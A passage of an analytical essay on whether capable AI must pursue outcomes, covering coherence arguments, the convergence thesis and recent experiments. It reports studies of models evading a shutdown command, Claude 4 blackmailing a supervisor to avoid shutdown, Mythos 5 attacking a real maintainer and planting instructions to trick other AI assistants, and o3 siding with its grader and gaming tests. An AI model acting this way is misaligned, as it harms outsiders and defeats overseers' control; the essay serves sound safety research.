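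Others doubted that the difference mattered much, and one said that an agent with a gap was only slightly different from an expected utility maximiser. Thornley agreed about an agent with one gap, but said that an agent with many could behave quite differently. He also conceded it could well be true that someone who tries to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding precisely how it works, will probably get something very close to an expected utility maximiser. He wanted to refute only the idea that a powerful agent of some other kind would later have to become one. So a pessimist and Thornley can agree about what careless developers will probably build, but if they are right, it won't be because of money pumps.

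### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that critics like Shah make too much of what is logically possible. Coherence alone can't rule out any behaviour, but it could still make some behaviour more likely. She suggests three ways this could happen. An agent may have a reason to resolve its own conflicting preferences. Whoever or whatever produces the agent may have a reason to make it more coherent. And coherent agents may have an advantage over incoherent ones.

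She imagines an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. An observer could invent a utility function that makes each purchase sensible. But if the bot's only goals are for its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, it is failing by its own standards, and either the bot or its makers have a reason to change it.

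Her other comparison is between two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the arguing couple is much more likely to drive off.

Grace expects this pressure to make agents more goal-directed as well as more consistent. An agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably end up valuing it at about twelve. It is unlikely to start caring about one exact sequence of trades, or about something unrelated to the balls. It will also waste less, so it will do more to bring about the outcomes it already favored.

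Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent, and the argument may not apply at all to an AI with nothing like preferences. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites some evidence from language models. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models mostly satisfy the expected-utility conditions. Qiu and colleagues found that models misapply Bayes' rule for updating probabilities but get much better with suitable training. These findings fit Grace's account, at least where developers want the improvement.

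*Revealed Rationality* also warns that a model can satisfy the conditions while pursuing misaligned objectives. A model with harmless objectives could satisfy them too. If an AI wants both to finish its program and to obey the people it works for, coherence gives it a reason to settle how much each matters, but doesn't require it to put finishing the program ahead of obedience.

### Yudkowsky's defence

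In a later session of their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why Yudkowsky was so sure that this kind of theory applied to real minds. Yudkowsky said that people might have to do homework to understand utility as he did. They would take an agent whose choices seemed to break the theory, work out how to pump money from it, and repeat this a few dozen times.

Ngo asked about values like honour and the instinct not to kill, which people often don't regard as means to an end. Yudkowsky replied that humans do have a consequentialist structure, and that their view of these values only showed how poorly they understand it. He thought the human brain was large but the coherence in it was simple, and simple patterns can carry over to very different situations.

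Ngo doubted how much one abstraction can predict. Yudkowsky's early writings emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter and then uses its greater intelligence to do so again. Powerful AI then arrived through deep learning instead. Yudkowsky said his old arguments were still true of their subject, but something else had happened first. Ngo pointed out that any forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will make the abstraction irrelevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that he had learned to say such things out loud. Similarly, even if a coherence theorem describes every maximiser perfectly, a forecast based on it needs a reason to expect maximisers.

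Yudkowsky gave a reason in a 2026 comment on Shah's argument, which he said completely missed the point. Almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that go in circles, as evolution did with animals. Training would destroy a preference for circular trades for their own sake, even though someone can always invent an agent that has one. He illustrated this with the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into another company's systems to steal the answers, as Simon Willison recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). Yudkowsky argued that an AI with arbitrary, circular preferences would have been too incoherent to do this.

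This argument is much better than the one from the theorem, because it at least describes something that happens to real AI systems. But another commenter pointed out that it combines the claim that agents good at steering towards outcomes will act roughly like utility maximisers with the claim that developers will keep training AI on long tasks and grading the results. The commenter found the second claim entirely reasonable, and strongly expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But the second claim is a prediction about companies, and the commenter knew of no airtight proof that AI must end up caring about outcomes in this way.

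Grading outcomes also doesn't remove every preference that isn't about outcomes. Going round in circles wastes resources in almost any environment, so training nearly always punishes it. Refusing to break the law puts a trading agent at a disadvantage only if illegal trades come up in training and are rewarded more than legal ones. If the graders catch illegal trades and mark them down, training will favour the agent that refuses. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works well against the twitching robot and less well against the law-abiding trader, which is the more important case for safety.

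The same commenter imagined a pretend stock market in a class of badly behaved teenagers who don't care about making fake money but care a lot about getting share prices to show funny numbers like 69 and 666. Nobody would bother to take the many easy profits. But a market can push towards coherence even if nobody in it wants to be coherent. As someone replied, the pranksters would soon run out of fake money, and traders who did want profits would then set the prices.

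### The convergence thesis

The conclusion of that reply is only that agents which pursue outcomes will end up in charge, not that every agent must pursue them. In early 2026, a participant in the discussion of Amodei's essay gave a very general version of the idea, called the *Convergent Consequentialist Cognition Thesis*. According to the thesis, patterns that steer the world towards states where they can steer it more will tend to dominate, because they outplay patterns that are worse at long-range planning, and competing values tend to lose influence over time.

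A "pattern" here could be an AI, an institution or even a circuit inside a neural network. The reasoning is that every agent has limited foresight and limited control over the future, and that any resources it uses for other aims can't go toward gaining power. Under enough competition, then, the agents that remain will be those that want power for its own sake.

A made-up calculation shows why this argument is appealing and how much it leaves open. Suppose one group of agents reinvests everything and its resources grow by 5% a year, while a second group spends a little on other things and grows by 4%. If the first group starts with 1% of all resources, it will have half of them after about 480 years. If the first group grows by 10% a year instead, it needs only about 82 years. The growth-seekers win in both cases, but a forecast for this century depends on which growth rate is realistic.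 A tax that cut the growth-seekers' rate to 3% would reverse the result. The second group could also keep both its values and its share by postponing its other spending until the contest was over.

The proponent believes the thesis but conceded that nobody has proved the strong version, and said that Amodei is not unreasonable to want a proof. In the proponent's view, the closest results so far are Turner's power-seeking theorems, which don't prove quite what the thesis requires. The proponent invited mathematicians to work on the problem.

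Competition of this kind could also happen inside a single AI. If one of its motives is about outcomes and the rest are rules or habits, the first might gradually displace the others. One objection is that an agent whose values change with the situation would have to act against those values to turn itself into a maximiser. The objector asked whether readers would take a pill that made them pursue one simple goal, and most people surely wouldn't. But someone replied that people who would refuse the pill can still build machines that pursue one simple goal, and that humans are busy designing new kinds of AI.

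*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* distinguishes rules that people chafe at, such as having to ask for permission, from rules they regard as part of themselves, such as being nice to a partner. People look for ways round the first kind but would resist losing the second. An AI might keep its rules after reflecting on them if they were like the second kind. But according to the post, nobody knows how to check this in a really advanced AI, since good behaviour in tests wouldn't be enough.

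### The feedback gap

Another participant in the 2026 discussion replied that the convergence thesis needs two separate claims. The first is that conditions favouring consequentialist reasoning are inevitable, and the second is that consequentialism is inevitable once those conditions exist. The participant thought the first claim was the one that needed defending.

This participant and several collaborators had proposed that the main condition is the *feedback gap*, the amount of delay, uncertainty or inference between an action and the feedback on it. A language model learning to predict text gets feedback on each word immediately, so the gap is tiny. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, got its feedback, a win or a loss, only at the end of each game. On this account, small gaps favour imitation, while large ones favour instrumental reasoning and the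 pursuit of power.

The two examples fit the account but don't test it very well. AlphaZero's programmers built a search over moves into it, so the wait for a result can't explain all of its planning. It also had a large gap and never sought power over anything beyond the board. The range of actions and situations in training must therefore matter too, whatever effect large gaps have.

If the account is right, a defender of the thesis has two options. One is to show that market forces will push companies towards long, autonomous tasks, where the gaps are large. The other is to show that consequentialist patterns will emerge and take over even where the gaps are small. The participant found the market argument plausible but called that an intuition. Without one or the other, the participant said, the thesis describes a risk that depends on our choices. (The participant didn't think that AI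 of the imitative kind would necessarily be safe.)

The proponent liked the idea but suspected that the feedback gap affects only how fast AI drifts towards consequentialism. Even AI trained by imitation might drift that way over many generations, because some of what one model writes becomes training data for the next, and the patterns most likely to be passed on would spread. The proponent hoped that someone could prove a version of this. The proponent gave up on proving that market forces always lead to consequentialist AI, because some civilisations can coordinate, but still expected virtually all civilisations like ours to end up building it.

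Developers can also choose to make the gap smaller. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* describes a training method called MONA, which rewards only the current step and adds an overseer's judgement of the action, much like the hourly reviews in the imagined six-month project. The post cites MONA as evidence that simple versions of such training can work. Whether companies will accept any loss of performance is a commercial question.

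### Tools, agents and the price of restraint

People were arguing about that question long before the convergence thesis. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that superintelligence could arrive as a large collection of services, each built for particular tasks, with no general agent in charge. The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued that agents would outcompete such tools. In his view, a tool that waits for a person to approve every action is slow, while a system that can act can also choose which data to learn from and how to use its computing time, so it should become better at thinking as well as at acting. Companies would then turn their tools into agents whether or not the designers wanted this.

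Shah has cited Google Maps as a planner that isn't dangerous, because it finds a route and a human does the driving. Another researcher objected that Google Maps works within a map that people gave it, whereas a general AI has to build its own model of the world. The researcher also thought, much as Yudkowsky did about Ngo's planner, that it matters little who carries out the plan, because someone who has read and understood it might as well let the AI do the rest. This last argument explains well why customers want agents.

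Gwern's forecast has held up well, because AI companies now sell agents as ordinary products. But a customer who wants an agent may not want one that would do anything to achieve its goal. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* gives several reasons to expect that customers won't. Employers don't trust their staff to break rules whenever they calculate that doing so is best, and they will trust AI even less. Companies also don't want a faulty agent to lose all their digital resources. At roughly human levels of ability, an agent that cares only about the quality of its code should write code about as well as one that also wants to change the wider world.

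It is, however, much cheaper to train an agent on results than on conduct, because developers can grade a trading agent's profits every day, while courts may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The post suggests a rough upper limit on the extra cost, based on training an unrestrained agent and then training a second one to copy it except where it breaks a rule. The second training run would cost a lot of money, but the total would be of the same order of magnitude as the cost of one run. This method won't help if the unrestrained agent is capable enough to do terrible harm before anyone copies it.

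The post's author expects the demand for restraint to weaken as AI approaches superintelligence. Even responsible people will hand over more authority by then, overseers will find it harder to tell whether an AI is deceiving them, and companies that think they are in a race may decide not to pay for safety. The author thinks safety might take an extra trillion dollars and three years, or perhaps ten trillion dollars and ten years, and says nobody knows which.

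A pessimist can reasonably doubt that anyone would accept either drawback. This may even be a better reason for alarm than any theorem, because companies have strong incentives to save money and time. But it supports only the prediction that people will build consequentialist AI, not the claim that capable AI must be consequentialist. Regulation, customers or a bad enough accident could change how likely people are to build it. The international ban that Soares wants would be pointless if governments could never overcome this kind of competition.

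## What do today's AI systems show?

Companies already build AI for long, autonomous tasks, so we can check some of what the two sides expected when AI was much weaker.

### Predictions from 2021 and 2023

In the 2021 debate, Ngo described an AI that learns only to prove theorems, perhaps by practising on problems that another AI sets. He expected it could become far better than any human at this without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was underestimating how much proofs have in common with other kinds of thinking, and found it plausible that skill at proofs would carry over to making things and manipulating people.

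But Yudkowsky also said that his view of intelligence ruled out very little. A shallow mind, he said, might prove the ABC conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, by combining a vast number of memorised patterns with a very deep search. He thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if its general ability was that of a village idiot, but he worried more about one at Einstein's level. He also suspected that making language models bigger would not by itself produce artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of thinking about as well as people.

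The 2023 prediction came from a commenter on Soares's post about long-horizon tasks, who thought AI could do such tasks without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness". The commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that beat a random novel from an American bookstore at least half the time, according to judges who didn't know which was which. The commenter was 85% confident that, if so, an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could do it. Together these give about a 60% chance that an AI that tool-like could write such novels. Someone replied that the whole disagreement depended on what counted as "tool-like", which nobody knew how to measure. The commenter suggested having a panel of researchers rate how much a model seemed to want things.

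AI has since done much more than write novels. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a solution, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician disputes the credit for the method. By early December, according to a count on LessWrong, AI results had helped settle 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months.

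Ngo was right about the ability, but we can't tell from the proofs whether he was right about the goals, because a prover that secretly cared about things outside mathematics would produce the same proof as one that didn't. Yudkowsky's doubt about bigger language models hasn't had a clean test either, because companies also added a great deal of reinforcement learning, which Byrnes expects to make AI pursue outcomes.

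The mathematical results count against a crude version of the consequentialism premise, which holds that any AI able to solve hard, new problems would already be too committed to its own aims for people to use it. These systems solved the problem people gave them. To learn more about what such systems are pursuing, researchers have to look at their choices and mistakes.

### Steady preferences and erratic mistakes

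A system with lasting preferences about the world should at least have consistent ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for this consistency. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made the models choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair in both orders and more than once, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers.

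In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options formed a cycle like the one in the money pump. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

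Mazeika and colleagues also wrote 20 small scenarios in which an early state makes a good or bad ending more likely. Larger models tended to value the early states as means to the endings. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models seem to have drawn on some understanding of what leads to what.

This is fairly good evidence that models have something like stable preferences, which the motive reading requires. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, as pessimists would expect, but most were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion. These are also only stated preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny any such preference when asked directly. If two ways of asking can give opposite answers, neither reliably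 predicts what the model would do.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked whether AI fails by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if it picks a different answer each time. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, coding problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

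The longer a model reasoned or acted, the less coherent its errors became. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably less coherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about equally or somewhat less coherent on the hardest.

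In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got bigger, their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably. The researchers expect that future AI failures will sometimes look like industrial accidents, and are less likely to look like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

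That conclusion needs two qualifications. The first is that error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model gets better at everything. Suppose a small model has 0.20 of error from bias and 0.20 from variance, while a large one has 0.01 from bias and 0.04 from variance. The large model's error-incoherence is 80% instead of 50%, but its total error is an eighth as large.

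The tasks also had clear right answers, which Hägele and colleagues believe were close to what training had rewarded. They say that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as other errors shrink. Pessimists expect developers to reward the wrong thing, so the experiment doesn't test the case that worries them most.

The two papers are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues combined many short answers, which removes most of the noise, while Hägele and colleagues measured the noise. Hägele's team also found that averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. A model can lean the same way on average and still go wrong unpredictably in any one long attempt.

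An agent in the real world usually can't make 30 attempts and average them, so this noise should make today's models worse at steering towards any outcome, good or bad. But the models in the experiment date from 2025, and the agents that now finish day-long tasks must correct many of their own mistakes.

### Effort and persistence

A model might fail to get past obstacles, as the behaviour reading requires, because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They first measured how well each model did the parts of a task, and used that to estimate how well it could do the whole. The model's goal-directedness is then

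(actual result − random result) / (best result within its ability − random result)

Suppose a model is asked to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices average 15 cm, and the model has the ability to reach 18 cm but builds 17 cm, it scores 2/3.

The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10%. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error, so a model that was really trying would measure each block several times. All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but then built a poor tower from single measurements. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a perfect score.

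So these models could do useful work without being fully committed to it. But they are old by late-2026 standards, and the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model trained this way will take fewer measurements. A low score could therefore mean that the model has little drive, or that some of its drive is directed at another goal.

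*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of this sort with an examination of the model's internal activity, which bears on the mechanism reading. The agent performed well when researchers changed the task without making it harder, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals could affect its behaviour. To examine the internal activity, the researchers used probes, simple programs that try to read information about the goal from it before and after the model reasons. A successful probe would show that the activity contains this information. To support the mechanism reading, researchers would also have to show that the model uses the information to score possible actions.

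If Soares's argument about long tasks is right, persistence and skill at such tasks should rise together. In the workshop paper *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues started from a similar guess, that persistence, dexterity and adaptability might come before good performance on long tasks. They built small, cheap tests of these abilities and compared the results with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. One test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8.

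These results are preliminary, and the high correlations aren't very surprising, because a more capable model tends to do better at almost everything. The best predictor was a test of adaptability, which is interesting because adaptability could make an agent safer or more dangerous. An agent that changes its plan when a server fails is less likely to be stopped by accident, but if it also changes its plan when its user has second thoughts, the user can stop it more easily.

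### Ignoring a shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines two well-known experiments on what models do when someone is about to turn them off. In the first, Claude 4 could infer from invented emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In the second, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and went on to answer more problems between 88% and 95% of the time.

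This resembles the last step of Soares's argument, in which people who try to shut an AI down are one more obstacle. But Thorstad points out that the models had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3. In Grok 4 it fell only to 72%, and to 67% when the researchers made clear that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when they told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over every other.

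Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated further with three leading models. The models stopped resisting when the researchers explained how to shut down, which was to keep asking for the next problem. They also stopped when told that the shutdown was meant to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist this than an unexplained interruption. The best explanation for the earlier resistance is that the models were trying to finish the job and had misjudged which instruction mattered more, unless they recognised the test and behaved accordingly.

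Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no serious harm, that it was a single study of a single task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer that future AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They are less reassuring to operators, because an off switch that depends on careful wording may fail in an emergency. The experiment gives some support to the behaviour reading, though the user supplied the goal. The blackmail looks more like self-preservation, but it also comes from a single scenario, and the researchers had given the model the means to carry it out.

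### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents took similar actions against real people during a cybersecurity challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The agents had internet access. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that the institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions.

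In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm.

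Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

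After about four such edits, Mythos 5 more often than not described an attack as harmful and outside the task. But with all 16 edits in place, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, even though human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they saw supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but they say this is hard to establish.

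This is the strongest evidence so far for the behaviour reading. The agent kept going past a human reviewer and past information that it treated as decisive when asked directly. The experiment also shows why good answers in an interview are weak evidence of how a model behaves during a long task. But the goal came from the challenge, and nothing in the experiment suggests that Mythos 5 would have cared about the maintainer's project the next day. The sole-motive reading also fits badly with the 22 runs in which an explicit prohibition stopped the agent.

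One participant in an online discussion of AI goals argued that a goal doesn't need to last to be dangerous. An AI that works out in every session that power is useful would be about as risky as one that always wants power. The other participant replied that if people can set the goal for each session, they can also write limits in plain language that override it. Mythos 5's behavior partly supports both arguments. It acted dangerously with a goal it held only temporarily, and a plain-language limit worked 88% of the time. That rate is far too low for an agent with internet access, but the limit appeared in the model's summary of its own work, and the model might have followed an instruction from the user or developer more often.

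Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 varied, simulated challenges, each with a target the model had permission to attack. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when models held back, the main reason they gave in their reasoning. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
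|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring, because a model that stops only when it gets stuck may continue once it is more capable. OpenAI's later models do attack more often than GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 hardly attack at all, which would be surprising if competence alone produced this behaviour.

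The numbers are hard to interpret because the models' suspicions about the test could make them behave worse or better. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake might attack because nobody could be hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra said that its tools' responses were made up, so it might behave better with real ones. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested might instead behave well because of that suspicion. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, but Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real.

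We also don't know how common such attacks are outside tests. Anthropic searched its transcripts after discovering four similar incidents of its own, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation but was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, as far as we can trust a model to recognise misconduct by models like itself. All four happened in cybersecurity tests, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

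### What training strengthens

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that rewarding finished tasks during training contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, but they knew too little about its training to check. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) could study training more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, because some of them work at OpenAI and had versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

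The researchers wanted to know whether the model was becoming a *reward-seeker*, meaning a model that does whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what developers intend. The researchers therefore trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, and trained a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If both copies write in the style they were told the grader rewards, the model gives more weight to the grader than to the users.

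Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 were more inclined than earlier ones to side with the grader when it disagreed with another authority. Their preference changed comparatively little when the disagreement was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders.

Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

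This fits Christiano's suggestion about systems that come to want reward itself, and it comes closer than any of the other experiments to showing that training creates a motive. But the motive it suggests is an odd one for the doom argument, since a late version of o3 is very honest if it believes that honesty scores well. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses reward to protect some other aim, and only the second needs to care about the future beyond the task. They also limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested.

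Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training, partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. They give examples of models that recognised tests for reward-seeking and gamed them. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A clever enough reward-seeker can therefore pass such a test.

The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. Either this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, or the method can't detect it in every model.

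One possible explanation is that the variety of the training matters. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a mathematical toy model, supports this idea. It finds that even if thinking about reward is very rare at first, it can still become dominant if the training is varied enough. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI gets 10,000 training episodes. If they are all alike, a habit that suits them can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 different environments, a habit that suits only one environment can be reinforced only 100 times, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000 episodes.

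This is close to Yudkowsky's argument that training on many problems will favour patterns of thought that work on all of them, and it has the same gap. Other general strategies, such as working out what the user wants, could be rewarded just as often if the grading is good. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Such measurements could eventually replace this sort of argument. For now, the evidence supports a claim about what some training strengthens, which is weaker than a claim about what every capable system must be like.

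### Too weak to count, or already visible?

A pessimist can say that none of these systems is a fair test, because the doom argument is about superintelligence. Some evidence supports this. The research group Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Owen (2026) answers the question in his title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, with "No". If open-ended research is what requires a mind to pursue outcomes, these systems may not have needed to do so yet.

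A critic can answer that the pessimists keep changing the standard. Agents now handle some large engineering projects, which Soares said the models of 2023 were bad at, yet researchers still have to build special tests to find anything like a lasting want. The commenter who made the prediction about novels also predicted that by December 2025 the pessimists would have a new defence and a range of people would not have changed their minds.

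Other pessimists would say that Mythos 5's attack and the OpenAI model's break-in to Hugging Face's systems already confirm the premise. It is hard to combine this reply with the claim that today's AI is too weak to be evidence about the premise, because then its bad behaviour can't confirm it. Critics face a similar problem if they count the peaceful theorem-provers as evidence but dismiss the attacks as quirks of cybersecurity tests.

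Soares's own version largely avoids this problem, because he treats wanting as something that comes in degrees and grows with skill at long tasks. If he is right, we should expect agents that pursue their current task too hard and show few signs of wanting anything afterwards, which is what these experiments found in some models. We should also expect more of this behavior as models improve, unless developers successfully train against it.

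The attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. If this reflects a real change in behaviour, and the later model is at least as good at long tasks, then developers removed a dangerous form of outcome pursuit without giving up the ability that supposedly required it. If Mythos 5.1 mostly learned to recognise the test, it may still attack in situations it does not recognise as tests.

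## If capable AI does pursue outcomes, does catastrophe follow?

Suppose nobody can train the pursuit of outcomes out of a capable AI. Every such system would search over actions and score their predicted results (the mechanism reading), or even have lasting preferences about the future (the motive reading). That would establish step two of the pessimists' argument, but they would still have to explain why seizing power would be the AI's best available action.

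The second essay in Joe Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* sets out what it would take for an AI to seek power. Thorstad was criticising an earlier argument of Carlsmith's, and Carlsmith now concedes that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his past work. He says that one part of an AI's motives might give it some incentive to seek power, but that what it does depends on all its motives and options. He groups his conditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

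### Plans, motives and time

The agency conditions mostly match the mechanism reading. The AI has to be able to search for plans, choose among them and carry them out. Planning also has to drive its behavior in the case at hand, since a language model might plan well when asked but produce most of its output in some other way. The AI has to stick to a plan long enough to finish it. And its search has to include plans for going *rogue*, Carlsmith's term for seeking power in problematic ways that nobody intended. An AI could search for plans and score them without meeting this last condition, because its search may never reach such plans, just as the Moon engineers never considered seizing power.

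The motivation conditions are that the AI cares at least a little about some outcome, and that it cares about outcomes far enough in the future for gaining power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish some code might benefit from extra computing power, but it may not have time to steal any. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI that cares about the future no matter how distant, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short for seizing power to help. But some jobs, such as helping a company grow over five years, do require an AI to care about longer-term outcomes. An AI could also come to care about them by accident. For example, if developers train it to be harmless, it might start to care about minimising harm in the distant future.

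*Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes a similar point about goals that have a natural end, like baking bread or winning a particular chess match. A commenter on that essay doubted that a time limit gives much protection, because an AI that can hack computers can make its task last as long as it likes. It could also spend the first half of the task building a second AI with no time limit. Whether it would do either depends on its exact goal. An AI trying to get the highest possible score before the task ends has a reason to keep anyone from ending it, but moving the deadline wouldn't help an AI whose goal is to have working code by noon.

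Carlsmith expects AI companies to build systems that meet the agency and motivation conditions by default, or come close, because these are roughly the qualities of a good employee. He finds it much less clear that the incentive condition will be met, even for superintelligence.

### The takeover calculation

Carlsmith reduces the AI's decision to a choice between its best rogue option and its best alternative. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her choice depends on those odds and on four attitudes:

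- *satisfaction*: how much she likes her present job and salary
- *ambition*: how much she wants $10 million, given that she would have to spend it in hiding
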